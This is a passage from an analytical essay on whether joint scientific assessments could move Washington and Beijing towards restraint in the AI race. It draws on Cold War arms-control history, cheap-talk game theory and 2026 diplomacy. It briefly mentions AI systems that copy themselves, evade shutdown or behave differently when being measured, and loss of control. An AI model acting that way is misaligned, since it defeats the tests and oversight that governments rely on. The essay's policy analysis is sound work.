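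There is more reason to think that it influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that month. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had said it increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. In 2000, Gorbachev said that models made by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act. Both accounts are recollections, and he also had economic and political reasons to end the arms race. The treaty he signed with Reagan in 1987 eliminated a class of missiles, but these carried only a few per cent of the two countries' warheads, so the treaty did little to reduce the danger of nuclear winter.

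### Did scientists carry arms control to Moscow?

Scientists could also influence a rival government by persuading its experts in private. They had regular opportunities to do so at the Pugwash conferences, a series of Track II meetings that began in 1957. At a 1964 conference in India, two American scientists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. Many Soviets found this hard to accept, since protecting one's own people seemed harmless. In 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin was still justifying missile defence to President Johnson. But five years later, the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side only two defended sites.

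Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces the treaty to a community of American scientists and strategists who developed the theory of arms control, worked with officials on negotiating positions and passed their ideas to the Soviets. Matthew Evangelista makes a similar case for the 1980s, when an international network of disarmament advocates influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. He argues that the centralised Soviet system helped them because, although the leadership was hard to reach, an adviser who persuaded the top leader could change policy quickly.

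One objection is that leaders adopted ideas that already suited them. By 1972, the Soviet Union had good reason to fear an expensive missile defence race with a richer rival that had better computers. Gorbachev had already suspended Soviet nuclear tests when American scientists installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site in 1986. Participants also had an interest in claiming success. In a 1972 draft report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty.

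Still, Soviet leaders had many ways to save money or reduce tension, and didn't have to start by limiting missile defences. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without the talks, Soviet negotiators would not have proposed broad limits on missile defence or supported them enthusiastically, but that bargaining might have produced the treaty anyway. This seems about right. The scientists probably influenced the form of the agreement more than whether leaders wanted one.

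Evangelista's account of what happened after 1989 supports this conclusion. As the Soviet system opened up, disarmament advocates could campaign more freely but had less success getting their policies carried out. If contact alone were enough to turn ideas into policy, their influence should have grown.

### Which lessons apply to AI

The cases differed in ways that help explain their results.

| Case | Was the question narrow and testable? | Could each side check the data? | Did the finding favour one side? | Were leaders looking for an agreement? |
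|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test detection, 1958–59 | Yes, but with few tests to learn from | Partly; most underground data was American | Easy detection favoured the Soviet position | Yes, on conflicting terms |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Yes | Yes, through shared trials | Less clearly | Only from the early 1990s |
| Nuclear winter | No | Each could run models, but not test the outcome | It seemed to favour Moscow | Increasingly after 1985 |
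| Pugwash and missile defence | Partly | Partly | Limits could save both sides money | Yes, by the late 1960s |

The question of whether racing to advanced AI would end in catastrophe most resembles nuclear winter, because scientists can study parts of the process but cannot run the event itself as an experiment. Whether a particular AI system can copy itself or evade shutdown is closer to the seismologists' question, because experts can agree on a test and repeat it. But AI models, unlike earthquakes, can behave differently when someone is measuring them, and a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next.

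Rival states would find it harder to check each other's data on AI than on nuclear tests. An underground explosion sends waves across borders, where a rival can record them with its own instruments, but a company can develop an AI system without producing such a signal. Either government can test the other country's released models, but the most worrying evidence may come from unreleased ones. Nuclear scientists had a milder version of this problem in 1958, when neither side would reveal how well it could detect the other's tests. Fedorov claimed that the Soviet Union had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer. The Americans had attempted 32, but only 30 had worked, so his figure could not have come from detection alone. He may have got it from intercepted radio messages.

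As with the Cold War findings, a warning about AI could look like an attempt to help one side, either by slowing the leading country down or by stopping the other from catching up. In 1959, Bethe accepted a theory that hurt his own cause, but the Soviets remained suspicious of the American delegation. Suspicion could also persist if American or Chinese AI scientists reported evidence that went against their own government's interests.

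The dispute over the Nevada data also shows the danger of basing an agreement on a fixed scientific finding. New evidence about AI arrives much faster than new evidence about underground explosions did. If two governments agreed on a test for dangerous AI, they would need to decide in advance how to revise it. Otherwise, whichever side asked for a change could face the accusation that Tsarapkin made.

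The Group of Scientific Experts showed that joint technical work can begin before leaders want an agreement. The group had almost two decades to prepare because the physics of seismic waves stayed the same while governments decided whether they wanted one. AI scientists cannot count on that much time, so waiting for better relations between the United States and China would be riskier for them than it was for the seismologists.

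## Why might a government dismiss a joint assessment as a strategic move?

A government may suspect that a warning about AI is a trick, as some critics did with nuclear winter. If the government slowed its AI development in response, its rival might gain whether or not the warning was true.

Strategic discounting means giving a message less weight because its source may gain from being believed. Some discounting is sensible, and economists have studied how much in their work on cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice or commitment from the sender.

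### Why talk of danger proves little

The game theorist Robert Aumann made the basic argument in 1990. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) retells it as a stag hunt between Artemis and Calliope. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing, and the other, with the rabbits to herself, gets 8.

Before they set out, Artemis says she will hunt stag. If she thinks Calliope believes her, she does best by keeping her word, because hunting stag would get her 9 and hunting rabbits would get her 8. But she would want Calliope to believe her even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because being believed would get her 8 instead of 7. Artemis would make the same promise either way, so Calliope learns nothing from it.

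In the worked example too, a state that races does better if its rival holds back. It gets 1 − 6p if the rival holds back and 0.5 − 5.5p if the rival also races, a difference of 0.5(1 − p), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. A state that means to race therefore has every reason to talk about the danger, so its speeches or its signature on a joint report do not show that it will hold back.

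In experiments, people believe such promises more often than this argument predicts. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students, play games for money. In versions of the stag hunt without messages, between 29% and 40% of choices were cooperative, depending on the payoffs. When one player first sent a note stating their intended move, the share was 91%. Notes had almost no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where 79% of senders promised to cooperate but only 12% of those kept the promise.

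Notes made little difference in the stag hunt when senders had to choose their move before writing. Charness also describes an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players could send messages. After both had promised to cooperate, they did so only half the time. They did so 96% of the time in a similar game where a defector gained nothing from the other player's cooperation.

Governments are more like the senders who chose before sending their message, since their countries' companies are already spending heavily on AI by the time officials comment on a report. A government that puts the risk below the 6.7% threshold is also in a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which the students' promises were nearly worthless.

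### How suspicion weakens a finding

An assessment is mainly about the technology, not anyone's plans. A suspicious reader can learn from it only if its authors would have said something different had their findings been different.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. An honest panel studying the question has an 80% chance of saying "high" if the risk is high, and a 20% chance of saying so by mistake if it is not. Out of 100 cases, the risk is high in 20, and the panel says "high" in 16 of them. It also says "high" in 16 of the other 80. Hearing "high" therefore raises the government's belief from 20% to 50%.

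If the government sees a 50% chance that the panel would say "high" whatever the actual risk, perhaps because the panel's sponsors want to slow a competitor, it would expect to hear "high" in 18 of the 20 dangerous cases and 48 of the 80 others. Hearing "high" would then raise its estimate of the chance of danger to only 27%.

If the government instead thinks there is a 50% chance that AI companies have captured the panel and would always make it say "low", it hears "high" in 8 of the 20 dangerous cases and 8 of the 80 others. Hearing "high" still raises its belief that the case is dangerous to 50%, the same as if it were sure the panel was honest, because a captured panel would never say "high".

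| What the government suspects | Belief after "high" | Belief after "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the panel is honest | 50% | 6% |
| A 50% chance that it always says "high" | 27% | 6% |
| A 50% chance that it always says "low" | 50% | 14% |

Suspecting a speaker of bias is a reason to discount only the claims that the bias would produce. A statement against the speaker's interest remains fully credible, as Hans Bethe's change of mind about test detection did in 1959. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has dismissed fears of existential risk, so a warning from him would be more persuasive than another from Yoshua Bengio.

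The difference between a 27% and a 50% chance that the risk is high could decide whether a government races. Suppose a race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe if the risk is high and a 1% chance otherwise. A government that trusts the panel then estimates the overall risk at 8%, above the threshold at which restraint can be stable. A government that suspects the panel of alarmism estimates it at 4.8% and races. With these numbers, even a 13% chance that the panel would always say "high" is enough to keep the estimate below the threshold.

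Repeating a warning does little to persuade a government that distrusts the panel issuing it. If a trusted panel does a second, independent study and again says "high", belief rises from 50% to 80%. If the suspect panel does the same, belief rises only from 27% to 28%, because a panel that always says "high" would say it again regardless of the actual risk. A government that distrusts an annual report could therefore read it every year without becoming noticeably more worried.

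It isn't obvious which bias a government should suspect in the UN's AI panel. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the European Union's delegate asked in June 2026 how the panel managed conflicts of interest, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. The panel's warnings deserve full weight if ties to industry make members play down the danger, but less if the members' governments want to hold America back.

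Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel, told delegates that its report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center". Consensus could plausibly lead a report to understate its members' concern, but a sceptical government could reply that a co-chair who wanted to alarm people would say the same thing.

### Why distrust makes messages vague

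Real cases usually fall between an honest panel and one that always gives the same answer. A scientist might want a government to be only somewhat more worried than the evidence justifies. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that when a better-informed sender and a receiver want different things, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth is in.

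For example, say the risk could be anything from 0% to 20%, with every value equally likely, and the government knows that its advisers want it to believe the risk is 2 points higher than it is. If the government took their figures literally, they would add 2 points. If it subtracted 2 points to compensate, they would add 4. However much it subtracted, they would add 2 points more, so it can't rely on any exact figure they give.

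The advisers can still say truthfully whether the risk is below or above 6%. The government then assumes the middle of that range, 3% or 13%. If the true risk is 5%, the advisers want the government to believe 7%. They have no reason to lie, because 3% is closer to 7% than 13% is, so they say "below 6%". If the true risk is 8%, they again have no reason to lie, and they say "above 6%".

With a bias of 2 points, the advisers can convey at most two ranges, and with 5 points or more they can convey nothing. But a vague message can still be useful, since believing the risk is around 13% puts a government well above the threshold for restraint. The AI reports leave out numbers for other reasons, mainly because the experts disagree. But if governments thought a panel was slightly biased, they might learn no more from a precise probability than from a broad range.

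### Why neutral experts may not be believed

A government might dismiss even neutral scientists. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that neutrality can make a messenger less credible. He studies mediators who tell one side in a dispute that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. A mediator who cares only about preventing war has a reason to say this even if it is false, because a frightened government is more likely to compromise. Each side knows this, so it ignores the warning.

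In 1982, after Argentina had invaded the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn its leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and he would have had reason to issue it even if it had been false. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd's explanation is that Russia was on Serbia's side, so it would have told him if he could safely hold out. (He acknowledges a rival account, in which Russia was no longer aligned with Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little.)

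Like the peace-loving mediator, scientists who care only about preventing an AI catastrophe have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since doing so might get both governments to slow down. By Kydd's logic, Washington and Beijing would each be more likely to believe a warning from people who wanted their own side to win the race, because those people would have said so if racing were safe.

An assessment might also have to persuade each government that it can trust the other, and a partisan messenger is poorly suited to that. Kydd (2006) argues in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* that mediators in a single encounter can build trust only if they care about the issue, hold moderate views on it and do not find conflict too costly. Those who favour one side, or who want only cooperation, are ineffective. So if Washington trusts a scientist's warnings about AI because she wants America to win,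 she may be the wrong person to tell it that China will hold back.

Reputation can make up for some bias, since a mediator who expects to be needed again has a reason to stay honest. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies risk more by lying, because a free press is more likely to expose them. Both points are reasons to prefer standing panels to one-off statements. But a reputation for honesty is hard to earn if the warnings can't be checked, and nobody can check a probability of catastrophe against past cases.

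Mediators also depend on what the parties tell them. Kydd points out that a state with a reason to bluff to its opponent has the same reason to bluff to a mediator whom the opponent trusts. The AI panels have a similar problem because they rely heavily on test results that companies choose to share, so a government could doubt the data even if it trusted every scientist on a panel.

### What Beijing suspects

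Chinese experts are mainly suspicious of how the United States might use the language of safety. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views that scholars published around President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. These views aren't official policy, but they help shape the debate in China.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on testing and safety incidents, but only if they were reciprocal. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against making security "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers as threats. She feared that a genuine concern about a few extreme risks would become a reason to contain Chinese technology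 in general.

American export controls on advanced chips give China grounds for this fear. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argues that the United States should reject any deal that eases the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. That position is defensible, since the controls serve purposes other than safety. But if Washington keeps the controls while calling for restraint, officials in Beijing can reasonably see the call as a request to accept second place in AI.

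This objection doesn't depend on what a government thinks of the science. In the worked example, if China expected a payoff of only 0.4 from mutual restraint instead of 0.6, because restraint would leave it short of chips and permanently behind, its threshold for choosing restraint would rise from 6.7% to 10%. A risk estimate of 8% would then justify restraint for the United States but not for China.

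These suspicions have not led Chinese experts to dismiss the assessments altogether. An essay in the same collection, from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cites the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that managing AI's risks has become a global issue. Britain's AI Security Institute helps run the report's secretariat, so Chinese authors could easily have rejected it as a Western product. But they conceded little by citing it, because they used it to argue that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective governance, which gives China equal standing with its rival.

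### What Washington suspects

The fullest public statement of American suspicion is a speech that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) described risk-focused "obsessions" as excuses for "bureaucratic management and centralization". He said that policies made in the name of safety increase the danger of AI being used for "tyrannical control", and that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI.

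He also argued that concentrating on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition. On this view, leading developers can afford expensive safety rules and their smaller competitors can't. This makes industry warnings hard to interpret. A company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest, but it may expect the resulting rules to keep competitors out. In the discounting example, a reader who can't tell the direction of the bias doesn't know which row of the table to use.

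American officials have also suspected China of using safety talks for other purposes. According to Singer, the Chinese delegation to official talks in Geneva in 2024 mainly wanted export controls on chips lifted, while the Americans had come to discuss extreme risks. A government worried about the danger might still bargain for the best terms it could get, so the request doesn't prove that Beijing disbelieves in the danger. But it would make an American official wonder why China wanted concessions in return for measures that would also protect China.

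The official objections to the UN panel combined several of these worries. On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the American representative called the panel and the related dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition this century.

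The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies her as Lauren Lovelace and reports two further reasons. She said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", and she called the selection of members "non-transparent". UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies.

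The panel's membership gives little support to the complaint about authoritarian influence. China has no more members than the United States, and both Americans are university researchers. China's request after the vote also doesn't look like an attempt to slow American AI. Its representative asked the panel to make "capacity-building", meaning help for countries to develop and use AI, a core issue. At the June briefing, the bloc of developing countries that speaks together with China asked how the panel would promote technology transfer and overcome intellectual property barriers. Washington has more reason to worry about demands for American technology than about an effort to halt American AI development.

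The US government's fear that the panel will lead to regulation is harder to dismiss. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* in September 2025 that the organisation's new mechanisms were "not top-down power grabs". The panel has no power to regulate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations, so as not to politicise the evidence. But other governments keep asking for policy advice. The developing countries wanted "concrete and actionable recommendations", and the EU asked how the panel would tell governments that its findings clearly called for action.

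The American position has also shifted. In August 2025, under the same president, the General Assembly approved the panel and the dialogue by consensus, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026, the month of the vote, the United States signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit along with 91 countries and organisations, including China, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. In July it sent a White House adviser to the UN's dialogue in Geneva. It appears willing to join discussions and sign declarations, but not to endorse a UN body that might acquire authority.

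The US refusal to back the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is harder to explain. Bengio said that the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The 2025 edition listed the Department of Commerce as a backer, and the department did not respond when a journalist asked why this had changed. The government may have objected to the content, or it may have been leaving international commitments in general, as it did with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

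### Three reactions that look alike

When a government refuses to endorse an assessment, it may disbelieve the finding, distrust the people who produced it, or accept the finding but oppose the policy it expects to result. Officials often mix these reasons in a single speech, but what would change their minds depends on the reason.

| Reaction | Example from 2026 | Would the same finding from the government's own scientists help? |
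|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in the finding | Kratsios on "speculative risks" | Only if their evidence was stronger |
| Distrust of the messenger | Lovelace on bodies open to authoritarian influence | Yes |
| Acceptance of the finding, rejection of its expected use | Trump on superintelligence | No, because it already accepts the finding |

President Trump's remarks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 come closest to acceptance. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he said that superintelligence could be beneficial but also had harmful elements that required careful management, and he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He did not say how harmful it might be, so his remarks could reflect either a belief in catastrophe risk or a much milder concern.

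Ukraine's abstention in February was a clear case of distrust. Its representative supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Replacing him might have won Ukraine's vote. Different members would probably not have changed the American vote. Lovelace did not name any expert she objected to in the remarks that the United Nations and the Associated Press reported, and her complaint about the UN's mandate would apply to any panel it set up.

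President Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 shows how to distinguish distrust of a scientific assessment's source from opposition to a related policy. Once the US National Academy of Sciences had largely confirmed the IPCC's science, distrust of the IPCC could no longer explain his position, so his remaining objection was to the policy.

Officials' stated reasons may also not be their real ones. A government that believes in the danger but wants to win the race anyway would find that awkward to admit, and it can easily complain about a selection procedure instead. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary can make the same complaint to avoid a quarrel with scientists.

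The rival sees only the refusal and has to guess the reason. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington believes in the danger. Because this administration dislikes UN bodies in any case, Beijing expects it to vote against a UN panel 60% of the time if it believes in the danger and 90% of the time if it doesn't. The American vote should then lower Beijing's estimate only to 40%. If Beijing overlooked that dislike and thought a believing government would vote no only 10% of the time, its estimate would fall to 10%. It would then have far less reason to expect American restraint, even though Washington's view of the technology might not have changed.

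### Whether a shared danger makes warnings honest

Supporters of assessments can reply that warnings about AI differ from ordinary strategic claims between rivals. A catastrophe would harm the state that issued the warning as well as the state that heard it, so neither should want to mislead the other.

The reply is partly right. If China warns the United States that racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, American officials may suspect a trick to make them stop while China races on. But if China believes its own figure, it has no reason to exploit American restraint, because in the worked example it would get 0.40 by racing alone and 0.60 from mutual restraint.

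American officials would still have to decide whether China was sincere. If China privately puts the risk at 3%, it gets a payoff of 0.82 from racing while the United States holds back, so it has a strong reason to claim the risk is 10% to encourage American restraint.

| China's private estimate | If the United States races | If the United States holds back | What China gains from American restraint |
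|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Races and gets 0.34 | Races and gets 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 10% | Races and gets −0.05 | Holds back and gets 0.60 | 0.65 |

China wants American restraint whether or not it fears an AI catastrophe, so it would issue the same warning either way. Shared danger gives a government that fears catastrophe a reason to tell the truth, but a government without that fear still has a reason to lie. The warning alone should therefore not change American beliefs about the risk. The same would hold for an American warning to China.

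Farrell and Rabin mention an exception in a footnote about companies that agree to keep prices high. A proposal to collude is credible if the punishment for cheating would leave the cheat worse off than if the companies had never colluded. In the worked example, an AI catastrophe does not punish cheating in particular, because it is just as likely when one state races as when both do. To make a state with a 3% estimate stop wanting its rival's restraint, the penalty for racing alone would have to be at least 0.485, nearly half the value of winning. Other states would have to impose that penalty.

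Tricking a rival into holding back would also be harder than the suspicion implies. A state that believed there was a 10% risk of catastrophe would still race unless it was at least 69% confident that its rival would hold back. To exploit the United States, China would have to convince it both that the danger was real and that China would hold back. A government that takes an assessment seriously while watching its rival closely therefore runs little risk of being deceived, and has less reason to reject the science as a precaution than officials sometimes suppose.

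Joint authorship further weakens the suspicion that an assessment is a strategic move, because American and Chinese scientists can't both be trying to slow only the other country. But they could all want to slow both countries. A government that believes its own lead is safe would think this biases them towards rating the risk as high, even if it accepted that every author was sincerely afraid.

Governments can find better evidence of a rival's sincerity in its actions at home. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and he described the administration's plan as a strategy for winning the AI race. If Washington now warned Beijing that racing could end in catastrophe, Chinese officials would learn more from whether those plans changed than from the warning.

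## Have Washington's and Beijing's beliefs about AI risk moved closer?

The American and Chinese governments publicly agree on more about AI in late 2026 than they did at the start of 2025. Both want to keep terrorists and criminals from misusing it, and they have promised to alert each other to serious incidents. There is much less evidence that both believe racing could end in a loss of control, the belief that could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

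### What would count as evidence

Nobody outside a government can see its estimate of catastrophe risk, so rivals and researchers have to infer it from what officials say and do. From weakest to strongest, the evidence includes:

1. speeches and summit statements, which cost almost nothing
2. policy documents, especially those that tell a government's own officials and companies what to do
3. spending and binding rules at home, which use up money and political support
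4. costly restraint, such as delaying an AI system that would have brought a military or commercial advantage.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing fears losing control of AI. A Chinese leader might give a speech calling for safe AI either way, with a 90% chance if Beijing is afraid and an 80% chance if it isn't. Hearing the speech should then raise Washington's estimate only to 43%. Suppose instead that Beijing orders a leading Chinese laboratory to postpone its best model because of doubts about controlling it. If a frightened government is ten times as likely to do that as an unconcerned one, the estimate should rise from 40% to 87%.

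Binding rules can be strong evidence of a government's concerns about AI, but only about the risks they cover. China's 2021 regulations on recommendation algorithms deal with matters such as transparency, so they reveal little about whether officials fear losing control of advanced AI.

### What comparisons of the two countries found

The most systematic comparison, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), uses 44 policy documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, corporate white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two authors independently graded the overlap between the countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, then discussed their grades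 until they agreed.

Siddiqui and colleagues found at least moderate overlap on every major kind of risk they tracked except privacy. One area of strong overlap was the concern that users know too little about AI systems and their outputs. The study left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells audiences at home. That makes their finding better evidence of belief than a joint communiqué would be.

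But two governments can agree that AI systems are opaque or unreliable without either expecting a catastrophe. The grades measure whether the countries describe a risk in similar terms, not how likely they think it is. The American evidence relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded before the study came out. Because the documents show only one point in time, they can't show whether the countries were moving closer.

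The researchers have some connection to the efforts whose influence is in question. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, and his co-author Stephen Clare is a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*. These connections are no reason to doubt the coding, though a reader may want someone else to repeat it with documents from 2026.

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by experts and policymakers and found open concern in both countries about extreme risks. They concluded that many American policymakers and experts recognise dangers from both malicious use and loss of control.

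Some of the quoted statements are less clear than that conclusion. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King warned about misuse, saying that advanced AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Other policymakers wanted to learn how likely and how large the risks from artificial general intelligence were, so they apparently hadn't settled on an estimate. A collection of quotations also can't show how common a view is, because someone looking for concern will find it whether many officials share it or only a few.

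### The official talks

Washington and Beijing had already agreed on wording about AI risk in November 2023, when both signed the declaration of the Bletchley summit. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, it acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. That declaration is the baseline for judging whether their beliefs have moved closer since.

| Date | Result | Danger it addressed |
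|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | First official AI talks | Extreme risks for the Americans; chip controls came first for the Chinese |
| November 2024 | Statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Automated nuclear war |
| May 2026, Beijing | Agreement to open a new official dialogue | Powerful models reaching non-state actors, by the American account |
| September 2026, Washington | Agreement on a channel for reporting AI incidents | Incidents that spread or that the other side misreads |
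| November 2026, Shenzhen | Agreement to involve humans in military decisions, by the American account | Autonomous military AI |

The delegations in Geneva were badly matched. The United States sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese team. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, these talks produced the statement on nuclear weapons later that year. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks have also claimed some credit for the statement, and the public evidence doesn't settle who deserves it.

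Official contact on AI risks then stopped. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would "not be won by hand-wringing about safety", and Siddiqui and colleagues observed that the new administration avoided the word "safety". The two governments' official positions were further apart than they had been at Bletchley.

Washington and Beijing began talking about AI again after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, and he expected them to start within four to eight weeks. Just before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington had suggested a wider subject, saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

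The talks took about 18 weeks to start. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). One drawback of this setting is that officials who are also bargaining over tariffs may treat concern about AI as something to trade.

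Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel at a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. Both say that the dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits", but neither names any risk.

Washington and Beijing differ most clearly in what they call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese announcement still calls it AI. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so an American official who talks about its dangers isn't necessarily talking about systems that could overpower people. Trump's remark in Shenzhen that superintelligence had harmful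 elements is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that he believes AI could cause a catastrophe.

In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could eventually support an "if-then" agreement, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

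Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He first spoke of "any military decisions" that AI makes and then of "major military actions", a much narrower promise. Either version goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the promise limits only how armed forces use AI, so both governments could keep it while racing to develop AI.

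On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the dialogue's next round as scheduled for that month, but as of 5 December there was no public report that it had taken place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, in Miami.

The incident channel was also mostly a promise. Public statements had not explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier lines of communication have a poor record. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, for example, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

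### Misuse is easier to agree on than loss of control

A government can fear that terrorists will use AI and still choose to race. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that racing would lead to a catastrophic attack by people misusing AI, but thinks it could cut this to 2% by guarding its models and screening their users. In the worked example, racing with those safeguards against a restrained rival is worth 0.88 and mutual restraint is worth 0.60, so the government races. If it instead saw a 10% chance of losing control of AI and knew of no safeguard that works, racing against a restrained rival would be worth only 0.40, and it would prefer mutual restraint.

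The two dangers overlap. A laboratory in a hurry may neglect security and have its models stolen, and several leading Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download. Fear of misuse could therefore be a reason for restraint, but most governments would probably restrict model releases before they slowed development.

The public evidence of shared concern is much stronger for misuse.

| | Misuse by non-state actors | Loss of control |
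|---|---|---|
| United States | Bessent's stated aim for the talks; a security order and memorandum in June 2026 | Bessent on human judgement; Trump's dismissals of the danger |
| China | A statement on terrorists and criminal networks at its July 2026 AI conference | Xi's calls for human control; warnings from think tanks |

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that holds talks with Brookings, writes that the American documents from June place AI safety within national security and emphasise cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use. In July, Xi devoted one of the four main parts of a speech in Shanghai to AI safety and urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

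That phrase could refer to a commander approving a strike, officials supervising AI companies, or people being able to stop a system that pursues goals of its own. Only the last concerns loss of control in the sense that matters for racing. A leader can also use the phrase without thinking that control is likely to fail.

The best sign that loss of control has reached the official agenda is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), published in October 2026 by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. Citing people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations, it reports that the November round could start with what counts as a "major risk" and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control. The talks could also settle which incidents the governments must report, how quickly, and what happens if one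 of them doesn't.

Chinese officials would be unlikely to propose defining a serious loss of control if they thought the idea was nonsense. But the proposal shows that the discussion was at an early stage. According to the account, the two sides can't coordinate if they define major risk differently. Governments that still have to agree on a definition can't have compared their estimates of the probability.

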